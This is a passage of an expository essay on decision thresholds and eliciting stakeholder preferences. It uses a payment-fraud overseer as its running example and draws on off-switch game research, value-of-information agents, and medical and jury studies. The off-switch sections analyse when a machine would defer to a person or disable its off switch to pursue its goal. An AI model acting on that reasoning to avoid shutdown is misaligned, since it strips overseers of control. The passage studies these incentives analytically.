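The range shrinks mostly from the top. At p = 0.40, a correct "release" leaves stakeholders with even preferences only 0.2 better off, but a mistaken "release" leaves cautious stakeholders 3.0 worse off. An overseer should therefore be reluctant to let one unreliable answer cancel a hold when fraud is fairly likely. Whether Bayesians and believers in imprecision agree about when to ask also depends on answers being reliable, since when they aren't, even a free question may not be worth asking everywhere in the band.

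### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers use the same calculation to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason.

In their game, a robot wants to maximise a person's utility but does not know what it is. The robot has three options. It can act immediately, which gives the person an unknown utility U. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, in which case the person either allows it or switches the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action with utility U, the robot's incentive to wait is

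Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The first term is then E[max(U, 0)], so Δ equals the value of asking with U in place of D. A robot that proposes to hold the payment run at p = 0.20 has an incentive of 0.3 to wait for permission.

The paper's first theorem is that if the person is rational in this sense, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the person stops the robot, it can infer that the action would have been harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a standard planning agent can replace its uncertainty about rewards with their mean only if it cannot learn more about them, whereas this robot can learn from whether the person switches it off.

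The result requires the person's choice to depend on U. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would be no better than choosing the best action immediately, and usually worse. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs, because the person can only repeat the robot's choice or make a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability of allowing the action is

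π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more mistakes. In the payment run with β = 1, a cautious stakeholder would approve the hold 73% of the time, and one with even preferences would approve it 35% of the time. The value of asking falls from 0.3 to about 0.06.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

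Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person responds strongly to U. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. The paper's example of a robot that should not wait is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

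In their simulations, making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, because it stops relying on good information about what the person wants. Its actions are worth most when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from excessive uncertainty also grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Likewise, an overseer of payments that exaggerates its doubts will ask about many runs it already knows enough to decide.

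### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Normal beliefs and this particular pattern of mistakes are convenient assumptions, and they may not fit real people. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about U. They treat a person who makes mistakes as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed. The value of waiting then depends on five numbers: the probability that U is positive, its mean when positive, its mean when negative, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each of those two cases. With these, the expected utility of waiting is

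P(U ≥ 0) × r₊ × E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) × (1 − r₋) × E[U | U < 0],

where r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities of a correct choice when U is positive and negative. For the payment run with 20% errors, this is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.34, which is 0.14 more than deciding now. The formula is especially useful when people make one kind of mistake more often than the other.

Wängberg and colleagues go too far in presenting the five numbers as sufficient for any pattern of errors. The formula multiplies the average utility by the average accuracy, so it assumes that utility and accuracy are unrelated among positive values of U and among negative ones. If people are more careful when more is at stake, the formula underestimates the value of asking them. It is exact when U has only one positive and one negative value, as in the payment run.

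In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find it odd to model a fallible person as someone who minimises their own utility, and object that the machine in that model never learns the person's preferences. In their game, the person first sends the machine a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The machine uses these to estimate the person's utility function, then compares a new option with the current one. It can adopt the new option, keep the current one or defer.

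The conditions for deferring are the same as in the original game. If the person can make mistakes and the machine is uncertain, the machine must calculate whether deferring has the higher expected payoff, as the payment overseer does with its error rate.

Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 such decisions, in which each message contained 30 error-prone choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three methods that also represented uncertainty made similar decisions to one another, although some were much cruder than others. The researchers conclude that even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

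If messages burden the person, a machine that is certain of their preferences never defers, even if the person never errs, because a question would impose a burden c and reveal nothing new. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise such messages. But a machine that ignores the burden will ask whenever an answer has any value, and a person who is asked constantly may start answering carelessly. It would be better to use the true burden and make sure the machine is not overconfident.

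Their advice also depends on treating a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, but an overseer can do the first without the second. For example, an overseer who releases a run at p = 0.05 without asking saves everyone's time, and the stakeholders can still object if they have another way to stop the payments.

### When waiting for permission is not optimal

Even a person who never makes mistakes can give unhelpful answers if they lack information that the machine has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files, but the code suits only one of two versions of the operating system. The person knows which version is running, but only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Compatible code is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one, but running code meant for the new version on the old one crashes the computer, at a loss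 of 5. When asked, the person does best to approve the code if the new version is running and refuse it if the old one is. This policy blocks code that would have worked on the old version, so for some code the assistant does better not to ask.

A similar problem arises if the overseer asks stakeholders whether to hold a run but doesn't give them the forecast. A cautious stakeholder who thinks the chance of fraud is 0.05 will say "release", even though they would want a hold at the true figure of 0.20. The overseer can avoid this by stating the forecast in the question, or by asking about the stakeholder's trade-off and working out the decision from that.

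*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The dilation example shows how someone could fail to value learning, and the error rate of 37.5% shows when uncertainty about what one would learn is enough to make asking pointless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had another, it might disable the switch, learn what the person wants and then decide for itself. The theorem therefore gives a machine a reason to value information about preferences, but not a lasting reason to get it from the person.

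### When attention is scarce

Some recent AI agents calculate whether a question is worth asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent estimate how much each possible question would improve its decision, then subtract a fixed penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking with acting first and letting the user correct the result. Its assistant completed more tasks and matched users' preferences better than several alternatives, while asking fewer questions. A question is worth less when a mistake is easy to reverse. A needless hold can end early if the suppliers complain, but a fraudulent payment may never be recovered.

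The downside of asking a question is harder to quantify when many agents share one person, because each answer delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. An agent can search old records, ask the manager or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

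An agent with no other work, whose question is still waiting, should search again while

q(η + w/a) > c,

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the manager's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the manager is available in a period, and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the manager's time and an average wait of 1/a periods. If η and w are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should keep searching while the chance of success is above about 3%.

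It can be optimal for an agent to ask earlier when it has other work to do while it waits. In one example, the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75 when a single unit of work is added. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of whether agents are using someone's time well.

The order in which a manager should answer questions depends on all the tasks waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two, the manager should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the manager can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent may well find the answer itself and leave the manager free for the third task.

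Wang and colleagues propose counting against each question the delay it causes to other tasks, estimated from every pair of tasks. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the total cost under this policy averaged 0.07% more than under the best possible policy. Its saving over a policy that ignored these delays rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. But in their model, agents never act on a guess and all answers are correct, so the results are more useful for deciding whom to ask about first than whether to ask at all.

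For payment runs, the overseer can include the value of stakeholders' attention in the cost of a question. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the stakeholders can answer questions about only one run in ten. The overseer should act as if each question cost 0.25 and ask only when the forecast p is between 0.15 and 0.25, where an answer is worth most. Asking about the runs with the highest chance of fraud instead would waste questions, because everyone wants to hold those runs.

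### Waiting before asking

It can also be better to postpone asking stakeholders about their preferences. If a routine check due within the hour is likely to move the chance of fraud to 0.02 or 0.70, the overseer should usually wait for it, since they wouldn't need to ask after either result.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses this choice for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through its answer. The uncertainty is about whether the small model will succeed, not about anyone's values, but the timing problem is similar. At each step, the small model updates its estimated chance of success. At the last step, it should hand over the task if that chance is at most

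q − γ/L,

where q is the larger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the loss from a wrong answer. With q = 0.90, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.75.

Before the last step, the small model can continue for another step, which gives more information for deciding whether to hand over the task. In Shaikh's simulation, a rule that didn't account for this option handed over 68% of tasks, many at the first step, and got 93.4% of answers right. The optimal rule kept the threshold below 0.10 until the last step. It handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, at a lower cost.

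Shaikh also proves that poor calibration adds a loss of at most L times the average error in the model's estimated chance of success, provided the model uses the threshold at which handing over and finishing alone have equal expected losses. Confident errors do the most damage. When 30% of the small model's failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model asked for help less often. An overseer who is wrongly certain of the stakeholders' preferences faces the same danger, because they see no value in asking and so never discover the mistake.

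### Planning a series of questions

So far the overseer has asked at most one question. To ask more, the overseer can repeat the calculation after each answer and stop when no single question is worth asking. Chajewska and colleagues choose questions this way in their work on prenatal testing. But this method can stop too early, because a question with no value alone may be valuable as the start of a series.

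Suppose stakeholders' answers are wrong 40% of the time, with independent errors. At p = 0.20, the overseer should release the run only if the weight on the cautious hypothesis is below 0.375. One "release" answer lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.40, which is still too high to release the run, so asking only one question has no value. A second "release" answer lowers the weight to 0.31, which is low enough. If the overseer asks a second question only when the first answer is "release", the plan gains 0.028 and takes 1.5 questions on average. It is therefore worthwhile if the loss from asking each question is less than about 0.019.

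Boutilier treats elicitation as a planning problem of this kind, called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, an agent chooses a series of actions without seeing the true state of the world directly. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The agent can ask a question, which has a cost and changes its beliefs, or make a decision, which ends the process. The value of a belief P is the larger of two amounts: the expected utility of the best immediate decision, and the value of the best question,

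−c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r).

The sum runs over the possible answers r to question q. The term c(q) is the question's cost, P_r is the updated belief after answer r, and V is the value of that belief if the agent continues to choose well. The factor γ can give less weight to later results. Because V appears on both sides of the definition, each question's value includes what the agent might gain from later questions.

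In Boutilier's example, a person likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six, but the agent doesn't know which two. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a seventh, safe decision guarantees a fairly good result. If we use the middle of each range of utilities, the safe decision is worth 0.75. Learning that the person likes one particular outcome still leaves two possible pairs, and the best risky decision is then worth only about 0.73. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore asks nothing and takes the safe decision, because one question cannot change its choice. Two well-chosen questions can identify the right pair and lead to a decision worth 0.95.

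Planning ahead takes much more computation because the agent must work out the value of every belief it might reach. Boutilier approximates these values in advance. This took hours on a 2002 computer for a problem with four outcomes, but the agent could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximations were so crude that the agent frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. The payment run has only two hypotheses and two actions, so an overseer can work out a short series of questions exactly.

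## How stated preferences go wrong, and by how much

Many errors in stated preferences are systematic. The wording of a question, or the units people must answer in, can push most answers in the same direction. Asking several times usually corrects for random slips, but it only repeats a systematic error. The best measurements of these errors come from medicine, where doctors make the same threshold decision thousands of times and hospitals keep records.

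### Six thresholds for one treatment

Hospital patients sometimes develop blood clots in their veins. Heparin, a drug that slows clotting, cuts the risk by 46% but makes serious bleeding more likely, so guidelines recommend it only for patients at high risk of clots. The guidelines don't specify what probability counts as high. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism*, estimated this threshold in several ways. They surveyed 214 hospital doctors and applied each resulting threshold to the predicted risks of 47,889 patients in ten hospitals.

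| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Patients at or above it | Expected clots and major bleeds per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' stated views | 5.4% | 3.4% | 17.4 |
| Common risk score | 1.5% | 19.3% | 16.3 |
| Doctors' behaviour | 1.25% | 26.2% | 16.0 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1.0% | 30.2% | 15.9 |
| Best statistical cut-off | 0.9% | 35.2% | 15.7 |
| Net benefit, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% | 15.1 |

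The cost-effectiveness threshold is the risk at which heparin costs $100,000 for each extra year of healthy life. The risk-score and statistical thresholds involve no explicit judgement about values. In the last column, patients at high risk of bleeding are assumed never to get heparin.

By their own stated threshold, doctors would treat about one patient in 30. Their behaviour implies a threshold about a quarter as high.

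In the first of the survey's two questions about the threshold, doctors gave the probability of a clot they would consider high, on a scale from 0% to 10%. The median answer was 5%, the midpoint of the scale, which people without a clear view often choose. A doctor might also think a 2% risk is worth treating but not "high".

The second question was how many patients they would be willing to treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50. Treating N patients who each have a risk t prevents 0.46 × t × N clots on average, so the threshold is

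t = 1 / (0.46 × N).

For N = 50, the threshold is 4.3%. Mittman and colleagues report 5.4%, which is the threshold for N = 40. The corrected figure is still more than three times the 1.25% implied by doctors' behaviour. At 1.25%, doctors would treat 174 patients to prevent one clot, far more than the typical doctor claimed to accept.

The middle half of the doctors' answers ranged from 20 to 100, which correspond to thresholds from 10.9% down to 2.2%. At least one doctor answered 1, which corresponds to an impossible threshold of 217%. That doctor had probably not considered that heparin prevents fewer than half of clots.

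The behaviour figure is also doubtful. It is the predicted risk at which a fitted curve shows half of patients receiving heparin, and only 26% of patients were at or above it. If doctors treated all of those patients and half of everyone else, they would treat 63%. The actual rate was 61%, so if the figure is right, treatment barely became less common as risk fell below it. If doctors had treated the riskiest 61%, their cut-off would have been below the median risk, which was about 0.7% among patients without a high risk of bleeding.

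Doctors' behaviour also reflects more than their values, because hospitals have spent decades encouraging this treatment. An overseer who infers preferences from past decisions may therefore be measuring the effect of old rules and incentives.

### Asking about strokes or about bleeds

Doctors face a similar choice with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin makes strokes less likely but bleeding more likely, and aspirin does the same to a lesser extent. Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 doctors who treated the condition and 61 patients at high risk of developing it.

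The interviewers used flip charts that showed what would happen to 100 patients over two years. Without treatment, 12 would have a stroke and 3 would have a severe bleed. In some scenarios the interviewers fixed the reduction in strokes and varied the number of extra bleeds, alternating between high and low numbers until the person's limit was clear. In others they fixed the number of extra bleeds and varied the reduction in strokes.

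Dividing bleeds by strokes gives the number of bleeds that people treated as equivalent to one stroke:

| Question | Patients' average answer | Doctors' average answer | Bleeds per stroke, patients | Bleeds per stroke, doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most extra bleeds for 8 fewer strokes (warfarin) | 17.4 | 10.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Most extra bleeds for 3 fewer strokes (aspirin) | 14.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
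| Fewest strokes prevented to justify 2 extra bleeds (warfarin) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The patients' ratio varies by a factor of more than four, though the same people answered all three questions. If we treat these ratios as values of B/H, the thresholds are 0.31, 0.17 and 0.47. At p = 0.20, an overseer using the second threshold would hold the payment run, and one using either of the others would release it.

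Some of this variation comes from the limits of the scale. The interviewers stopped at 22 extra bleeds, and 57% of patients reached that limit for warfarin, so their true ratio could be well above 2.2. The interviewers also counted strokes only in whole numbers, and 74% of patients chose the minimum of one, so the 1.1 is probably too low as well.

The doctors' answers suggest that the limits are only part of the explanation. Preventing eight strokes is 2.7 times the benefit of preventing three, but the doctors accepted only about 1.5 times as many bleeds for it. People often react too little to the size of a benefit. Warfarin also requires regular blood tests, so some of its benefit may have offset that inconvenience.

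### How much patients differ

A single threshold for all patients would suit few of them if their values vary widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues estimate the range for patients who have already had a clot and could take rivaroxaban, a newer drug, to prevent another. They use a bleeding risk of 4.8% and a reduction in clots of 81.2%, so the threshold is

t = v × 0.048 / 0.812,

where v is how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. If the two are equally bad, t is 5.9%. If a bleed is three quarters as bad, which they describe as typical, t is 4.4%. If a clot is 22 times as bad as a bleed, t falls to 0.3%.

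This range from 0.3% to 5.9% comes from assumed values of v, and the 0.3% seems to rest on a misreading. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite the study of strokes and bleeds for the figure of 22, but there it meant 22 extra bleeds per 100 patients in return for eight or three fewer strokes. That makes a stroke equivalent to 2.75 or 7.3 bleeds, which raises the lowest threshold to 2.1% or 0.8%. The threshold could still be lower than that, because 22 was the highest answer the interviewers allowed.

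According to Tom Fahey's commentary on Devereaux and colleagues, some people would accept only one extra bleed in return for eight fewer strokes. For them, a bleed could be up to eight times as bad as a stroke, which gives a threshold as high as 47%. A few extreme answers may be mistakes, and people may feel differently about clots in a vein than about strokes. Still, the original data suggest that the upper end of the published range may be too low and that patients' thresholds could vary more than that range.

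### Gambles and years of life

When health researchers measure utilities with a standard gamble, the lottery is usually a cure that carries a risk of death. The main alternative is the time trade-off, in which people state how many years of full health would be as good as, say, ten years in their present condition.

Someone who would accept a risk of death of up to 10% gives their condition a utility of 0.90. If the same person would give up two of the ten years, that answer gives a utility of 0.80. These numbers are illustrative, but gambles usually give higher values than time trade-offs. The economist Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that distorted probabilities and a strong dislike of losses raise the values from gambles, while the errors in time trade-offs partly cancel out.

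A small change in utility can greatly change the threshold. In the payment run, where utility is scored from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, lowering the utility of a day's delay from 0.90 to 0.80 doubles the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20.

### Distorted probabilities

People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this with a curve that turns a stated probability q into the weight a person gives it:

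w(q) = q^γ / (q^γ + (1 − q)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, people weight probabilities without distortion. Hines uses an experimental average of 0.71 and shows how this affects standard gambles. Utilities from standard gambles are calculated as if people weight probabilities correctly, so any distortion is mistaken for part of their utilities.

Suppose a cautious stakeholder compares a guaranteed delay, worth 0.90, with a gamble between a clean run and a fraud. They should be indifferent when the chance of a clean run is 90%. But with γ at 0.71, a 90% chance feels like much less, and they are indifferent only when the chance is about 97%. The overseer would record a threshold of 0.03 instead of 0.10. For a stakeholder with even preferences, the recorded threshold would be 0.44 instead of 0.50.

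Correcting for the average distortion is not enough, because the distortion varies from person to person. Within one standard deviation of the average γ, the cautious stakeholder's stated threshold could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.05. In studies that Hines cites, the curve explained only 39% of the departure from undistorted weighting.

Hines also checked whether the distortion could invalidate minimax regret's guarantee, using a computer to search 81 pairs of simple gambles for plausible utilities and distortions that would make the true regret larger than the calculated maximum. The search found them for 44% of the pairs, with errors of up to 0.215 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when γ stayed within one standard deviation of the average.

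In a second search, Hines fixed the order of the outcomes and kept only the pairs in which neither gamble was obviously better. All of these pairs, 36 of the 81 (44%), could break the guarantee, so the two searches probably found the same ones. The results show how often a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen with real people.

The gamble trade-off method avoids the distortion by asking people to compare two gambles with the same odds. They first name an amount of money, y₁, that makes the gambles equally attractive when it replaces the lowest prize in one of them. They then name a larger amount, y₂, that does the same when y₁ is the lowest prize in the other. Because the odds are identical, the distortion cancels, and the step up to y₁ must be worth as much to them as the step from y₁ to y₂. These questions take more effort to answer than yes-or-no questions, and they require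 outcomes that can vary continuously, like money.

### Choosing one option and paying more for the other

Sometimes two questions give contradictory rankings as well as different numbers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets of about equal average value. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, such as a 99% chance of $4, and the other a lower chance of a larger prize, such as a 33% chance of $16.

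The participants first chose between the bets in each pair, then priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. These contradictions are called preference reversals. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers or weak incentives caused the reversals, but in 1979 they found the same pattern when people played for real money.

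Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced most preference reversals to the prices people stated. When people have to answer in dollars, they give too much weight to the dollar amounts in the question, so they overprice bets with large prizes.

An overseer who asked stakeholders what they would pay to stop a fraud could run into the same problem. The money at risk would dominate their answers, and they would give less weight to a delay that mainly causes worry and extra work than they do when choosing between holding and releasing. Their prices would then give a higher B/H, and so a lower threshold, than their choices would.

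### Asking the wrong people

Even accurate answers can mislead the overseer if they come from people who won't bear the consequences. The patients in Nova Scotia would accept 17.4 extra bleeds on average to prevent eight strokes, while the doctors would accept only 10.3. Doctors who relied on their own values would therefore withhold warfarin from some patients who would want it.

*Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* (Okumura, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) found a similar gap in a discrete-choice experiment with 152 patients and 164 doctors. In this kind of experiment, people repeatedly choose between imaginary treatments, and researchers infer how much weight they give to each feature. Patients gave the risk of a disabling stroke 2.6 times as much weight as the risk of major bleeding, while doctors weighted the two equally.

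In Türkiye, patients and heart specialists weighed stroke prevention against major bleeding similarly. Kılıckesmez, Aras and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Patient Preferences for Oral Anticoagulation Therapy Decision Making*, asked 230 patients and 194 heart specialists to pick the most and least important treatment features from a series of lists. Patients gave stroke prevention 57% of the total importance and major bleeding 20%, a ratio of 2.9. Specialists gave them 73.9% and 23.4%, a ratio of 3.2. The main difference was that patients also cared about practical matters, such as regular blood tests.

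These ratios are harder to turn into a threshold, because the lists did not specify how many strokes a drug would prevent or how many bleeds it would cause. Nearly all the patients were also already taking an anticoagulant. Both the Japanese and the Turkish study had drug-company employees among their researchers.

Doctors and patients may also answer differently because they know different things. In *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues (2008) point out that the Nova Scotia interviews did not emphasise the inconvenience of warfarin or the risk of dying from a bleed. Doctors may have filled in these details from experience, while patients judged only what the charts showed, which would explain some of the apparent difference in their values.

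Alonso-Coello and colleagues planned a new study with fuller descriptions. They would randomly assign doctors to answer either as if they were the patient or as someone advising a patient, since people may accept a risk for themselves that they would not recommend to others. The resulting study, *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2015), concluded that values varied widely among both doctors and patients, and that the two groups would often disagree.

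Because values vary widely within each group, replacing doctors' average values with patients' average values would solve only part of the problem. Likewise, an overseer of payments should not expect one supplier's preferences to represent those of the others.

### The standard of proof in criminal trials

A juror's decision to convict has the same structure as a decision to intervene, with p as the probability that the defendant is guilty. B is how much better it is to convict than to acquit a guilty defendant, and H is how much better it is to acquit than to convict an innocent one. In 1975 Michael Fried, Kalman Kaplan and Katherine Klein derived the usual threshold formula from the values of these four outcomes.

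The law requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" but gives no number. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 0.91.

People who state a threshold directly often choose one near this level. When Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked in 1971 what probability of guilt should be required to convict, members of a jury pool gave an average of 79% and students 89%. *Legal standards by the numbers* describes a survey in which about a third of judges answered 100%, a third 90% or 95%, and a third 80%. A judge who really required 100% could hardly ever convict, so that answer probably expresses how seriously the judge takes the standard.

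Asking people to value the four verdicts gives a much lower threshold. A 1979 trial simulation compared three methods, with the results below. The last column shows how many wrongful acquittals would be as bad as one wrongful conviction.

| Method | Average threshold | Wrongful acquittals |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the four verdicts | 0.52 | 1.1 |
| Direct question | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Inferred from verdicts | 0.73 | 2.7 |

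The first row implies that a juror should convict when guilt is only slightly more likely than innocence, a legal standard few people would defend. Connolly (1987) describes the same conflict between the two kinds of question in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals*. *Decision theory and juror decision making*, which used questionnaires about rape, robbery and consumer fraud, also puts jurors' thresholds well below the legal standard.

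The low thresholds predict verdicts surprisingly well. Dane (1985), in *In Search of Reasonable Doubt*, had 168 students read a trial transcript and compared their decisions with those each method predicted. The most accurate methods were the one based on the four values and the one that infers a threshold from verdicts, though the second had an advantage because it uses the verdicts it is meant to predict. Two such different thresholds can both predict well if few jurors put the probability of guilt between them.

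The direct question may not measure a juror's own values, because someone asked what "reasonable doubt" means is interpreting a legal phrase, much as the doctors were interpreting "high risk". In a review of earlier research, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, report that even one person may regard any probability of guilt from about 0.50 to over 0.90 as meeting the standard. Mock jurors also set a higher threshold when the judge's instructions defined reasonable doubt as "any doubt" than when they defined it as "substantial doubt".

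Researchers disagree about whether people demand more proof for more serious crimes. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) describe one study in which people required less proof for rape than for shoplifting, and several others that found the opposite. Either result is consistent with the formula, because both kinds of mistake are worse when the crime is more serious, and the threshold falls if B rises faster than H.

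### Settled or constructed preferences

Psychologists and economists disagree about whether these inconsistencies are errors in reporting preferences that people already have. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no trade-off in mind until someone asks for one, and then work one out using whatever the question makes prominent. Plott argued in 1996 that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, so anomalies should fade with experience.

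Devereaux and colleagues cite several studies in which patients' thresholds stayed the same over time, which seems to support the first view. But people can also stick to an answer that began arbitrarily. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with digits in the top fifth offered about $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two similar products, so their prices were consistent with one another even though a random number had set the general level.

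People may also adjust their preferences to fit what they have already done. In one study that Devereaux and colleagues describe, patients taking warfarin required a smaller reduction in strokes to justify the treatment than patients not taking it. Devereaux and colleagues suspect that the patients were defending their earlier decisions. The same result could occur if preferences had not changed, since people who especially fear strokes are more likely to have chosen warfarin.

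If stakeholders have a settled trade-off, the overseer can look for questions with small biases, correct for the known ones and combine the answers. If stakeholders construct their preferences as they answer, there may be no earlier trade-off to recover, and by choosing the question, the overseer partly chooses the threshold. Each view could be true of some stakeholders. A supplier who has lived through a fraud and several late payments probably has firmer preferences than one who has never thought about either.

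Under either view, an overseer can show people their conflicting answers and let them decide which to keep. Devereaux and colleagues describe a study that did this with two methods of advising patients on treatment: flip-chart trade-offs like their own, and a calculation of the best treatment from the patient's utilities. The methods often recommended different treatments. After seeing their own results from both, over twice as many patients said they would rely on the trade-offs as on the calculation. They may simply have found the trade-offs easier to follow, but the overseer would at least be using an answer that stakeholders had endorsed after seeing the alternative.

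## What bad elicitation does to each method

Every method for setting a threshold starts from a record of what stakeholders value, and that record can be wrong in several ways. We can compare the methods by introducing the same errors into the record each one uses. H is always 1, and the error-free answers are split equally between the usual values, B = 9 and B = 1.

The first fault is that one answer in twenty is spurious and gives B as 99, perhaps because someone typed a 9 twice. The second is that all the stakeholders share a bias. They wrongly believe that an insurer would refund most of the loss from a fraud, so their answers put B between 1 and 1.86 when it is really 9. The third is that the answers are vague. The stakeholders say only that their threshold is between 0.05 and 0.95, which puts B between about 0.05 and 19.

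| Method | Sound answers | Spurious answer | Shared bias | Vague answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.412 | 0.095 |
| Minimax regret | 0.167 | 0.020 | 0.412 | 0.095 |
| Undecided band | 0.10–0.50 | 0.01–0.50 | 0.35–0.50 | 0.05–0.95 |
| 5% contamination | 0.161–0.172 | 0.093–0.172 | 0.408–0.415 | 0.091–0.099 |

In the last two columns, averaging gives each end of the range half the weight. In the bottom row, the overseer gives 95% of the weight to an equal-weight belief and allows the other 5% to go to any recorded value of B. For the spurious answer, the main belief is still the original 50–50.

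### One extreme answer

Averaging weights the spurious answer by how common it is. The mean of B rises from 5 to 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 99 = 9.7, so just over half of the new mean comes from 5% of the answers. Minimax regret does not depend on how common each answer is, so its threshold would be 0.020 even if only one answer in a thousand were wrong. Averaging would then give a threshold of 0.164.

If all forecasts are equally common, stakeholders with even preferences lose an average of 0.11 per run at the original threshold of 0.167. The loss rises to 0.17 at a threshold of 0.093 and 0.23 at 0.020, because the overseer holds many more clean runs.

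The contamination class handles this fault best. The hold at p = 0.20 and the release at p = 0.05 are both still robust, and the overseer learns that the decision depends on whether to believe the odd answer only for runs with p between 0.093 and 0.172. With the undecided band, the run at p = 0.05 becomes undecided.

A wrong answer can also shrink the set of hypotheses. Suppose a cautious stakeholder says "release" by mistake when asked about a 20% chance of fraud, so the overseer deletes every B above 4. The stakeholder then correctly says "hold" at 30% and at 25%, and the overseer concludes that B is between 3 and 4. Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic preference elicitation by minimax regret*, note that the guarantees of such methods rest on very strong assumptions. In a later talk, Adam and Destercke (2022) show that after one wrong answer, further questions refine the wrong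 set and never recover the true preferences.

One remedy is to have people state how confident they are in each answer. If the stakeholder is 80% confident that B is below 4, values above 4 keep a plausibility of 0.2 instead of being deleted. The overseer then has a reason to ask about a 15% chance of fraud. An answer of "hold" would mean that B is above 5.7, which contradicts the earlier answer, so one of the two must be wrong. An overseer who had deleted the values above 4 would never ask, because the answer would seem obvious. Destercke (2026) suggests using such contradictions to repair the set of possible values and to start a critical discussion with the person. The drawback is that the overseer has to ask extra questions that look redundant.

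### A bias that everyone shares

With the shared bias, every method recommends a release at p = 0.20. Releasing is better at both ends of the recorded range, so an overseer who uses minimax regret reports a largest possible regret of zero when the true regret is 1.0.

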